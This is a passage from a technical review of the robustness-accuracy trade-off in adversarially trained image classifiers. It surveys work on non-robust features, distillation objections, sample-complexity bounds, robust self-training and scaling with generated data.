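| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. Random guessing would get 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about the same on Restricted ImageNet, so in every case the new network learned something from the altered pictures that helps it classify real ones. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the attack had added patterns that predict the class "cat" in ordinary photographs, although people can't see them. They also built a dataset limited to the features a robust network uses, and found that standard training on it gives some robustness.

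If normal networks owe part of their accuracy to such patterns, robust training has to take that part away. This explains why a loss occurs, but it doesn't prove that the loss is unavoidable, because robust patterns may identify the same pictures. The 43.7% is the accuracy a network reached with fragile patterns when the visible ones misled it. It doesn't measure how much of the 95.3% accuracy would be impossible without fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues concede that robust patterns might be enough. They describe an artificial problem with non-robust features of the same kind, in which standard training finds a fragile classifier but robust training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

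### The objection that the new network copies the old one

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the experiment is a hidden form of distillation. A trained network chose the alterations, so they contain information about that network, and the new network may simply recover that information.

Wallace showed that such an effect can occur without the alterations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, which gave it 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the 50,000 training pictures. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it labelled wrongly, unaltered and with their wrong labels. A new network trained on them reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. In another experiment, a network trained to recognise handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. A second network trained only on these pictures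 and labels then classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

Wallace's smallest example is the hardest to reconcile with Ilyas and colleagues' account. He scattered 32 points in a square, gave them random labels and trained a network to memorise them. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, got 23 of the 32 original labels right. Because the labels were random, the second network had no real pattern to learn, only the first network's decision boundary. However, Wallace tested it on the points the first network had memorised, while Ilyas and colleagues tested on new photographs, where copying a memorised boundary would not help.

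In their reply in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the word distillation but argue that features must be passing from one network to the other, since the effect also occurs between networks with different architectures. If the alterations exploited only quirks of the first network, the second would learn those quirks and fail on new pictures. They add that Wallace's mislabelled pictures have the same explanation. A half-trained network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass as a frog, and the next network will learn the same association, which is often correct.

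The green background in that example is a robust feature, so successful copying shows that the new network learned useful features, but not that they were fragile. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested how much robust features could contribute by training a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, using only ten features that provably withstand small alterations. With random classes, it reached 23.5% test accuracy, so robust features account for part of that result. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet result; the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. With fixed classes, the classifier reached only 6.81%, less than guessing. Ten linear features can't rule out leakage through more complicated ones, but the 43.7% total with fixed classes is much harder to explain by robust features than the 63.3% with random classes.

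Some adversarial examples exploit only a network's quirks. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed alterations that fool one network but not others, and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such cases exist and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. Nakkiran's result also supports them against Wallace, since it shows that training on pictures labelled with one network's wrong answers doesn't always let another network recover what the first network learned. More recently, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduced the relabelling experiment and proposed treating the two kinds of adversarial example separately. The distinction matters because giving up a useful feature may reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, while removing a quirk does not.

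### A loss that persists with unlimited data

The construction by Tsipras and colleagues needs a budget tuned to the gap between the classes. In a different setting, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, derives a loss of accuracy for any budget above zero. The model is a simplified linear version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. After training on many tasks, it performs in-context learning, which means that it predicts the label of a query from some labelled examples of a new task, called demonstrations, without changing its weights. The attacker may change only the query, never the demonstrations.

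Each task has two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. Tasks differ only by a random rotation. Kumano also assumes that the attacker's ℓ2 budget is smaller than the length of μ, that the transformer has enough layers, and that the training loss is a standard smooth one. With unlimited tasks and demonstrations, standard training leads to the weights Σ⁻¹μ, which give the highest possible standard accuracy. Adversarial training leads to (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. These weights give the highest possible robust accuracy.

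Standard accuracy falls whenever these two sets of weights point in different directions. That happens if the budget is above zero and the variance differs between at least two of the directions in which the class means differ. If the variance is the same in all of those directions, τ only rescales the weights and standard accuracy does not fall.

In an example with two features, the first has means of ±2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has means of ±0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The features are equally informative because each mean is two standard deviations from zero. The most accurate classifier divides each mean by its variance, which gives weights of 2 and 8, so it depends heavily on the second feature. But an attacker can reverse the second feature with a much smaller change than the first requires, so the robust classifier gives it less weight.

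| ℓ2 budget | Weights of the most robust classifier | Its standard accuracy | Its robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the most accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 and 8.00 | 99.77% | 99.77% | 99.77% |
| 0.24 | 1.90 and 4.44 | 99.69% | 98.63% | 98.31% |
| 1.11 | 1.00 and 0.47 | 98.68% | 84.30% | 34.69% |

The loss occurs at both budgets, and a shortage of examples can't explain it because the formulas assume unlimited data. It is only 0.08 points at the smaller budget and about 1.1 points at the larger one. At the larger budget, however, it is again unclear what the true label of an attacked input is. An attack of length 1.11 can move an input from the centre of its class to a place where about nine in ten unaltered inputs belong to the other class. Kumano's assumption allows this because it compares the budget with the distance between the means and ignores how narrow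 the classes are in some directions. The theorem proves that some loss exists but gives no minimum size for it.

Kumano also finds that robust prediction needs more demonstrations. To come within a fixed margin of the lowest possible error, standard prediction needs only one demonstration, while robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d, where d is the number of input values. This result requires stronger assumptions than the accuracy result, namely that the length of the mean grows like √d and that the attacker's budget stays within a constant distance of that length. With 10,000 input values, for example, the mean might have length 100 and the attacker a budget of 98. The attack then removes nearly all of the difference between the classes, and the classifier has to estimate the direction of the mean very precisely to use what is left. The theorem doesn't establish the same gap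 for smaller budgets.

Kumano tested six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on photographs from classes that were not in their training data. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6% and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. The 3.4-point loss on Caltech-256 is uncertain because standard accuracy varied by about that much across the five runs. The networks also had limited training data, so their losses can't confirm the part of the theory about unlimited data.

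### People as a counterexample

One objection to all these arguments is that human vision seems both accurate and robust. In the construction, human vision would be a strong feature with p close to 1. The labels of photographs also reflect what people see in them, so a pattern that nobody can see may correlate with the label but can't make it correct. If people could label every test picture correctly under every permitted alteration, an accurate and robust classifier would exist, and the theorem would not apply to photographs.

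The best networks outscore people on some benchmarks, so the human example can't settle whether the last few points of accuracy are compatible with robustness. Human robustness is also hard to measure. Attackers use a network's gradients to find the worst alteration, and nobody can do the same for a person. A person who is unaffected by a picture designed to fool a network has passed a much weaker test, and researchers have to show people such pictures to learn whether they pass even that.

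The objection also concerns only whether an accurate and robust classifier exists, whereas the measured losses come from training. Tsipras and colleagues point out that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a benchmark, current networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile patterns. Robust training would then lower their accuracy until they learned to replace those patterns with robust ones.

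## Arguments that the loss comes from too little data and the wrong training bias

Human vision is weak evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because nobody can attack a person as thoroughly as they can attack a network. For stronger evidence, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images of different classes are. They argued that the gaps are large enough for a classifier to make no mistakes even under attack.

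### Distances between the classes

If an attack can move each picture only up to a fixed distance, it can make two pictures identical only if they start within twice that distance of each other. If pictures of different classes are always further apart than that, an altered picture can have only one correct class. Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture in four datasets to the nearest training picture with a different label, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The datasets included MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

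| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between training pictures | Smallest distance from a test to a training picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Apart from a handful of pictures in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, any two pictures of different classes are more than twice the attack budget apart. On CIFAR-10, any two training pictures of different classes differ by at least 54 steps out of 255 in some pixel value, while the usual attack can move each value by only 8. The SVHN exceptions are two duplicates with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture, out of 73,257 training pictures.

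Yang and colleagues then describe a classifier that uses this room. For each class i, it computes a score from the distance between the input and the set 𝒳ᵢ of all possible pictures of that class:

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\operatorname{dist}(x,\mathcal X_i).$$

Consider a classifier that scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest picture of that class, divided by a constant r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. Suppose that pictures of different classes are always at least 54 steps apart. An unaltered picture of a dog is at distance 0 from the dog class and at least 54 from every other class. An attack of 8 steps changes each distance by at most 8, so the altered picture is within 8 steps of the dog class and at least 46 from the others. In general, if the classes are at least 2r apart, this classifier has 100% standard accuracy and 100% robust accuracy at a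 budget of r. Its scores are also locally Lipschitz, which means that they change gradually around each picture. A change of size s in the picture changes a score by at most s/r.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification. The measurements cannot establish this, because they cover only the pictures in the datasets, while the theorem is about all possible pictures. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that pictures close to another class must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

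The artificial problem by Tsipras and colleagues shows why this argument is weak. With 10,000 weak features, their theorem rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust at a budget of 0.06. Yet a sample from that problem would easily pass the distance test, which requires a distance of only 0.12. Among 50,000 inputs, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one weak feature, because 10,000 noisy values nearly always include a few large differences. Well-separated samples can therefore come from overlapping classes, although this doesn't show that the classes of photographs overlap, since photographs are not random noise. The ℓ∞ distance makes the test especially easy to pass, because one very different pixel is enough to put two pictures far apart.

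The theorem also does not provide a usable classifier. The scores require the distance to every possible picture of a class, and nobody has all those pictures. Using the training pictures instead gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training picture. This works only if a new picture of a dog is closer to some training dog than to any training cat. The measurements show only that the training cats are far from the new picture, and the nearest training dog may be even further away.

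Yang and colleagues also built proof-of-concept networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the datasets, to show that neural networks can represent such classifiers. They did not resolve how ordinary training could find these classifiers.

### How far robustness moves the boundary when classes overlap

Some classes probably do overlap, for instance where a blurred picture could show either a cat or a dog. Morris and colleagues study this case and bound how far robustness shifts the decision boundary from the most accurate one. The bound is proportional to ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth and to √ε if it has corners. Both results assume that inputs of some class occur everywhere and that, near the most accurate boundary, the difference between the two classes' densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from it.

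The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the most robust classifier assigned one class to a region that extends far into an area where the other class is more likely. Reassigning a ball within that region to the other class would correct some answers but expose some inputs near the ball's edge to attack. If the region extended far enough, the gain would outweigh the harm, so the original classifier could not have been the most robust.

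An earlier bound by two of the three researchers was proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)), where ε is the budget and d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 8/255, this factor is 0.999, so the bound is almost the same as it would be without the budget. The new bounds replace the factor with 0.18 for boundaries with corners and 0.03 for smooth ones, but each is still multiplied by a constant that may be large.

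An example with a single feature shows what a small shift means for accuracy. Suppose that 80% of inputs belong to class A, whose values average −1, and the rest to class B, whose values average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate classifier assigns values below 0.693 to class A and is right 88.8% of the time. With a budget of ε, the most robust boundary is

$$b_\varepsilon=\frac{\ln 4}{2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

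At a budget of 0.05, the boundary moves to 0.730 and standard accuracy falls by about 0.01 percentage points. At 0.1, it moves to 0.770 and accuracy falls by about 0.04 points. Doubling the budget roughly doubles the shift but quadruples the loss. The loss is small because the two classes are almost equally likely near the best boundary, so the classifier's choice there has little effect on accuracy.

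Yang and colleagues assume a gap between the classes and Morris and colleagues assume none, but both prove that the ideal robust classifier can be close to the ideal accurate one. However, their theorems concern the best possible classifiers, and a real network is limited in what it can represent and in what it can learn from its training data.

### Whether networks are complex enough

Another paper by Nakkiran from 2019, *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity*, attributes the loss to models that are too simple. As Morris and colleagues summarise it, Nakkiran describes a classification problem in which every linear classifier satisfies

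$$(\text{robust error})+(\text{standard error})^{\gamma}\ge 1$$

for some positive number γ. If γ were 0.5, for example, a linear classifier with a standard error of 1% would have a robust error of at least 90%. The restriction applies only to linear classifiers, so a more complex one can be both accurate and robust. On this view, a simple rule can be enough for ordinary pictures while robustness requires a more complicated one.

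Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, doubt that the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 happens because the network is too simple. Their adversarially trained network was complex enough to classify every training picture correctly, with and without an attack, and made mistakes only on new pictures.

This is good evidence that the network was large enough for its training set. It is weaker evidence that the network could represent a classifier that is right about nearly all pictures, because such a classifier may be more complicated than one that fits only the 50,000 training pictures. Network size also mattered in a later experiment, where Raghunathan and colleagues had to limit the budget to 2/255 because the smaller WideResNet-40-2 they used couldn't fit examples attacked with larger budgets.

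Computation may be another obstacle. Yang and colleagues mention an artificial problem by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn in which finding a classifier that is both robust and accurate takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate. Such a classifier exists in that problem, and the data may be sufficient, but training can't find it in a reasonable time.

### Why robust classifiers need more examples

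A network that fits its training images perfectly but fails on new ones generalises poorly, and the usual remedy is more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust classification can need many more examples than standard classification, whatever the training method.

In their main model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input follows a normal distribution around yθ*, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of the d features:

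$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d.$$

The learner isn't given θ*. If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a single labelled example is enough to reach 99% standard accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, the entries of θ* are all +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. The weights learned from one example are mostly noise. On a new input, this noise largely averages out over the 10,000 features, so the classifier is right about 99.7% of the time. But an attacker can exploit every weight at once, including its noise. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the attack reduces accuracy to about 28%. Averaging the weights over more examples reduces the noise, so robust accuracy rises to about 69% with two examples and 97% with four. A classifier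 with θ* as its weights would have nearly 100% accuracy with or without the attack.

Four examples are hardly a burden, but the number grows with the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues show that about ε²√d examples are enough, up to a constant factor, for budgets from d^(−1/4)/4 to 1/4. They also prove that no learning method can manage with many fewer. If the number of examples is below a constant times

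$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

the expected robust accuracy of any method is at most barely above 50%, which is what a classifier gets by always giving the same answer.

Whether robustness needs more data depends on the kind of input. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is either +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. As in their first model, one example is enough for standard accuracy, but linear classifiers need many more to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 removes any small alteration, so it needs only one example to be robust too. This may be why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a rounding step to an ordinary network on MNIST gave almost the best robust accuracy known at the time for a budget of 0.1.

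Robust learning can also need extra data when the classes are far apart. The normal distributions in the main model overlap, but *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that, in a case with well-separated classes, learning a robust linear classifier still takes more examples than learning an accurate one. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured therefore don't rule out a shortage of data as the cause of the loss. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

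These results explain low robust accuracy better than they explain the loss of standard accuracy. In the example with 10,000 features, learning from more examples improves both kinds of accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the need for more data to achieve robust accuracy doesn't explain why training for it should make a network worse on ordinary pictures.

### The gap between training and test accuracy

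Yang and colleagues measured how well several training methods generalise. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured against a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031. TRADES is a training objective that penalises changes in a network's predictions under attack. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The training accuracies are the test accuracies plus the published gaps.

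| Training method | Standard accuracy, training / test | Robust accuracy, training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.00% / 93.81% | 0.00% / 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 99.84% / 83.51% | 93.45% / 43.51% |
| Adversarial with dropout | 99.71% / 85.20% | 87.12% / 43.07% |
| TRADES | 98.93% / 84.46% | 91.23% / 48.58% |
| TRADES with dropout | 96.60% / 84.69% | 78.81% / 52.32% |

All five networks fit the unaltered training images almost perfectly, so the loss of standard accuracy appears only on new images. Adversarial training increases the gap between training and test accuracy from about 6 points to 16, and the robust accuracy it produces is 50 points lower on test images than on training images.

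Yang and colleagues report that dropout narrows these gaps and recommend combining it with robust training. But much of the narrowing comes from a worse fit to the training images. With adversarial training, dropout lowered robust accuracy by 6.3 points on the training set and 0.4 on the test set, so the gap shrank without any gain in robustness. With TRADES, dropout raised robust test accuracy by 3.7 points but lowered robust training accuracy by 12.4.

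Dropout had a larger effect on SVHN. With a weaker penalty, it raised TRADES's standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Dropout also helped the normally trained network, so the loss of standard accuracy fell from 4.0 to 2.6 points. With the same penalty on CIFAR-10, the loss fell only from 8.3 to 7.4 points. Better generalisation can therefore reduce the loss, but dropout alone leaves most of it.

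In the same experiments, Yang and colleagues tested whether robust networks are smooth enough, as the distance-based classifier would be, by measuring how sharply a network's outputs can change within the budget. On CIFAR-10, their measure fell from 426 for the normal network to 26 with adversarial training and 13 with TRADES. Greater smoothness didn't always bring greater accuracy, since strengthening the TRADES penalty made the network smoother but lowered its standard accuracy from 85.55% to 84.46%.

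### How a correct example can make predictions worse

In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues found a direct way for robust training to lower standard accuracy when data is limited. They studied linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. Even when the true rule is linear and perfectly robust and all labels are exact, adding correctly labelled examples can increase the error.

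This can happen because the model has more weights than training examples, which lets many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Training's tendency to produce some of these sets rather than others is called its inductive bias. In this analysis, training produces the set with the smallest Euclidean norm.

Take a model with three weights and a single training example, (0, 0, 1). The example determines the third weight but contains no information about the other two. Let their true values be 1 and 0. The minimum-norm fit sets both to 0. If the first input has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the expected squared error is

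$$1\cdot(0-1)^2+10\cdot(0-0)^2=1.$$

Now add the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, which is 1. The first two weights must then add up to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are 0.5 and 0.5. The error rises to

$$1\cdot(0.5-1)^2+10\cdot(0.5-0)^2=2.75.$$

The new point improved the first weight but worsened the second, which had been correct by chance. The second input varies much more, so a mistake in its weight adds more to the error. If both inputs had a variance of 1, the same point would lower the error from 1 to 0.5.

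An added point close to the original can change the fit as much as a distant one. If the true third weight is 1, then the training example (0, 0, 1) has the same label as (1, 1, 0) and every point on the line between them. Adding the point only 1% of the way along that line, with the same label, still forces the first two weights to add up to 1.

Raghunathan and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the general rule. Before the new data arrives, the fit is missing the part of the true weights that the original examples don't determine. In the example, this missing part is (1, 0). The theorem splits it into v, which the added data reveals, and w, which remains unknown. The change in error is then

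$$\text{Err}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})-\text{Err}(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})=v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v,$$

where θ̂_std is the fit to the original data, θ̂_aug is the fit to the original and added data, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. A positive result means that the added data helped.

The first term is the benefit of learning v, and it is never negative. The second term depends on how v combines with w, the part that is still unknown, and it can be negative. Here v is (0.5, 0.5) and w is (0.5, −0.5). Their second components cancel, so the original fit had the second weight right, and learning v without w makes it wrong. The first term is 2.75 and the second is −4.5, so the error increases by 1.75. With equal variances, the second term is zero and the error falls by 0.5.

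The theorem also identifies cases in which added data can't increase the error. One is when all inputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance, so that the norm used in training weighs mistakes the same way the error does. Another is when the examples determine every weight. In this setting, the loss requires both too little data and an unsuitable inductive bias, so correcting either one removes it.

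### From the linear example to real networks

A network trained on photographs is not a minimum-norm linear model, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Raghunathan and colleagues support the connection with a second artificial problem and experiments on smaller training sets.

In the second problem, the correct output is a staircase function of the input. Most inputs lie at whole numbers, where the correct output equals the input, so a straight line fits them well. But the output stays flat just to either side of each whole number, and a robust model has to fit these flat steps. In the 2019 simulations, the robust model did badly with 40 examples because it fit the steps where it had data but extrapolated poorly elsewhere. With 25,000 examples, it learned the whole staircase and had a lower error than the standard model. The 2020 paper proves that, in a version of this problem, the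 ratio between the two models' errors can grow without limit as the number of steps increases.

If the staircase is completely flat, robustness and simplicity no longer conflict. Robust training then lowers the error at every sample size because it makes the model less sensitive to noise in the labels. Raghunathan and colleagues saw a similar benefit on MNIST, where adversarial training lowered the test error most when examples were few, and the advantage disappeared as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had reported a loss of accuracy on the full MNIST training set, and Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network was initialised.

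The staircase also fits the finding that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the number of labelled images grows. But Raghunathan and colleagues cite work by Min, Chen and Karbasi on another artificial problem, where adding data first increases the loss under a weak attacker and then reduces it. If the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer, the loss persists even with unlimited data.

The same distinction explains why, with unlimited data, robustness still reduces accuracy in Kumano's model but not in the linear regression example. Kumano's classes overlap, so even a small attack can push some inputs across the most accurate boundary. In the regression example, Raghunathan and colleagues assume that an attack never changes the correct output. Their assumption is plausible for photographs and the usual attack budgets if the correct answer is what a person sees.

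### Robust self-training

If the problem is an unsuitable inductive bias, a better one should solve it. In the linear example, the minimum-norm rule ignores that mistakes in the second weight are ten times as costly. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore keep the requirement to fit the added point but choose the weights that stay closest to the original fit when each difference is weighted by the variance of its input:

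$$\min_\theta\ (\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})\quad\text{while fitting the original and added data}.$$

The first two weights must still add up to 1, but changing the second is now expensive. The solution is 10/11 and 1/11, with an error of

$$1\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{11}\right)^2+10\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{11}\right)^2=\tfrac{1}{11}\approx 0.09.$$

The added point that raised the error from 1 to 2.75 under the old rule now lowers it to about 0.09.

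This calculation needs the variances of the inputs, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. The weighted distance is also the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on new inputs. One can keep this difference small by labelling additional inputs with the standard model and training the robust model to match those labels.

Robust self-training works in the same way. Several groups proposed it in 2019 to increase robust accuracy. A network first trains in the standard way on labelled pictures, then predicts labels, called pseudo-labels, for a large set of unlabelled pictures. A new network then trains robustly on both sets. Its training objective includes the ordinary loss, which keeps its predictions on unaltered pictures close to those of the first network, and a robust loss, which keeps its predictions stable under attack.

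Raghunathan and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that, in linear regression with exact labels and unlimited unlabelled data, a model trained with robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the standard model. Its robust error equals its standard error, so attacks do not increase its error.

The first part follows from geometry. The weights that fit both the original and added data form a flat set that contains the true weights. Robust self-training picks the point in this set closest to the standard fit, so the lines from that point to the standard fit and to the true weights meet at a right angle, in the variance-weighted sense. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of these two lines add up to the squared distance from the standard fit to the true weights, which is the original error. The new error is the squared length of the second line, so it can't exceed the original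 error. In the example, the two squared lengths are 10/11 and 1/11, which add up to the original error of 1.

The extra labels may matter less in classification too. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) uses the normal-distribution model of Schmidt and colleagues to prove that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones can produce a robust classifier. The unlabelled inputs form two clusters on opposite sides of zero, and the single label shows which class each cluster belongs to.

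### Results on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. Every network in the table is a WideResNet-28-10, and the budget is 8/255.

| Training method | Unlabelled pictures | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
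| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency training | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Robust self-training raised standard accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7 points compared with adversarial training. Robust accuracy was measured with PGD, not AutoAttack.

The unlabelled pictures also help a normal network. Standard self-training, which uses the pseudo-labels without any attacks, reached 96.4%. Robust self-training scores 4.6 points below that, while adversarial training scores 7.9 points below standard training when neither uses the extra pictures. Robust self-training therefore removes about two fifths of the loss. Its standard accuracy is also 3.4 points below that of standard training on the labelled pictures alone, so the guarantee from linear regression doesn't hold for this network.

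Robust consistency training requires predictions on the same unlabelled pictures to stay the same under attack, but it doesn't tie them to a standard network's answers. Its robust accuracy is two points below that of robust self-training, while its standard accuracy is 8.6 points lower. This supports the theory that staying close to a standard network, and not just having more pictures, protects standard accuracy.

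The loss nearly disappears at small budgets. The next table shows results for the smaller WideResNet-40-2, averaged over two runs.

| Budget | Standard training | Adversarial training, standard / robust | Robust self-training, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.63% | 94.15% / 85.59% | 95.58% / 88.74% |
| 2/255 | 94.63% | 92.69% / 77.87% | 95.15% / 83.50% |

At both budgets, robust self-training has higher standard accuracy than standard training on the labelled pictures alone. The fair comparison is with standard self-training, which Raghunathan and colleagues don't report for this network. If the unlabelled pictures raised its standard accuracy by 1.2 points, as they did for the larger network, standard self-training would reach about 95.8%. Robust self-training would then be 0.2 points lower at the smaller budget and 0.7 points lower at the larger one.

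Training a network to resist rotations and shifts did not reduce its standard accuracy, even without extra pictures. The attacker could turn a picture by up to 30 degrees and move it by up to about a tenth of its size. With standard training, the same small network had 94.6% standard accuracy and 0.2% robust accuracy. Robust training tried ten random rotations and shifts of each picture and used the one on which the network did worst. This gave 95.0% standard accuracy and 73.9% robust accuracy. Both networks had the same architecture and labelled pictures, so the result supports the same-task claim for this kind of attack. Adding robust self-training raised standard accuracy to 95.8% and robust accuracy to 75.1%.

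Rotations may be easier because a turned or shifted picture is still a natural picture of the kind found in the test set, so learning to recognise it can also help with ordinary pictures. Resisting small changes to every pixel may require a network to give up patterns it would otherwise use. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabelled data could completely remove the loss for pixel attacks at the usual budget.

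## Training methods that reduce the loss

Robust self-training recovered part of the lost accuracy by training on extra unlabelled photographs, but suitable photographs are not always available. Since about 2021, researchers have generated extra training images instead. Others have changed the training objective or combined a robust network with a standard one.

### Generated training pictures

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. A picture generated for the class "ship" already has that label. Adversarial training can therefore use generated pictures just as it uses photographs, by attacking each one within the budget and updating the weights on the attacked picture.

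In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on more realistic generated images makes networks more robust. With a newer diffusion model, their networks reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which is 4.58 and 8.03 points above the previous records. The networks used no photographs from outside the benchmarks, yet they beat earlier networks that did.

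Generated pictures help a lot, even though the diffusion model learned only from the benchmark's own training pictures. A likely reason is that they make memorising harder. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 93% of its training pictures but only 44% of the test pictures. A network that trains on tens of millions of different pictures can't rely on memorising them.

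Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested how far this approach could go with 238 training runs on CIFAR-10. To fit their formulas, they varied the network's size from 6 million to 316 million weights, the number of generated pictures from 5 million to 100 million, and the quality of those pictures. They measured quality with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures, which is zero for a perfect generator. Their best generator had an FID of 1.65.

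They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the test loss L from the number of weights N and the number of pictures D:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.23}}+E.$$

Doubling the network reduces the first term by about 15%, and doubling the number of pictures does the same to the second. The last term, E, doesn't shrink with either, so it sets a limit. For perfect pictures, E is 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss into robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

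$$\text{Acc}_{\text{rob}}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to a robust accuracy of 89.8%, which is the predicted ceiling of about 90%. The ceiling is lower for images from current generators. For a generator with an FID of 1.76, the loss E is 0.56, which gives a ceiling of about 84%.

The 90% figure is a long extrapolation, since the best network in the study reached 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted another formula to their runs, with an E of 0.52 for perfect pictures, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. Both formulas describe only WideResNets trained in one particular way. Reaching 90% is predicted to take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

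Most of that computation goes into the training attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues measure it in forward passes, each of which computes a network's output once. A normal weight update takes as much computation as about three forward passes, while theirs takes 27, including 21 for the ten-step attack.

The scaling law also showed that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they used. A WideResNet-82-8 reached 93.11% standard and 71.59% robust accuracy with the same computation as Wang, Pang and colleagues used, but less than a third as many weights. The largest run used a WideResNet-94-16 and 500 million training examples, some of them repeated, and reached 93.68% and 73.71%. Another network, trained only on generated pictures, reached 93.27% and 71.7%.

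### Whether generated pictures would also help a normal network

Training on generated images raises both standard and robust accuracy. To measure how much it reduces the loss in standard accuracy, one would also have to train a network on the same images without adversarial training, which Bartoldson and colleagues didn't do.

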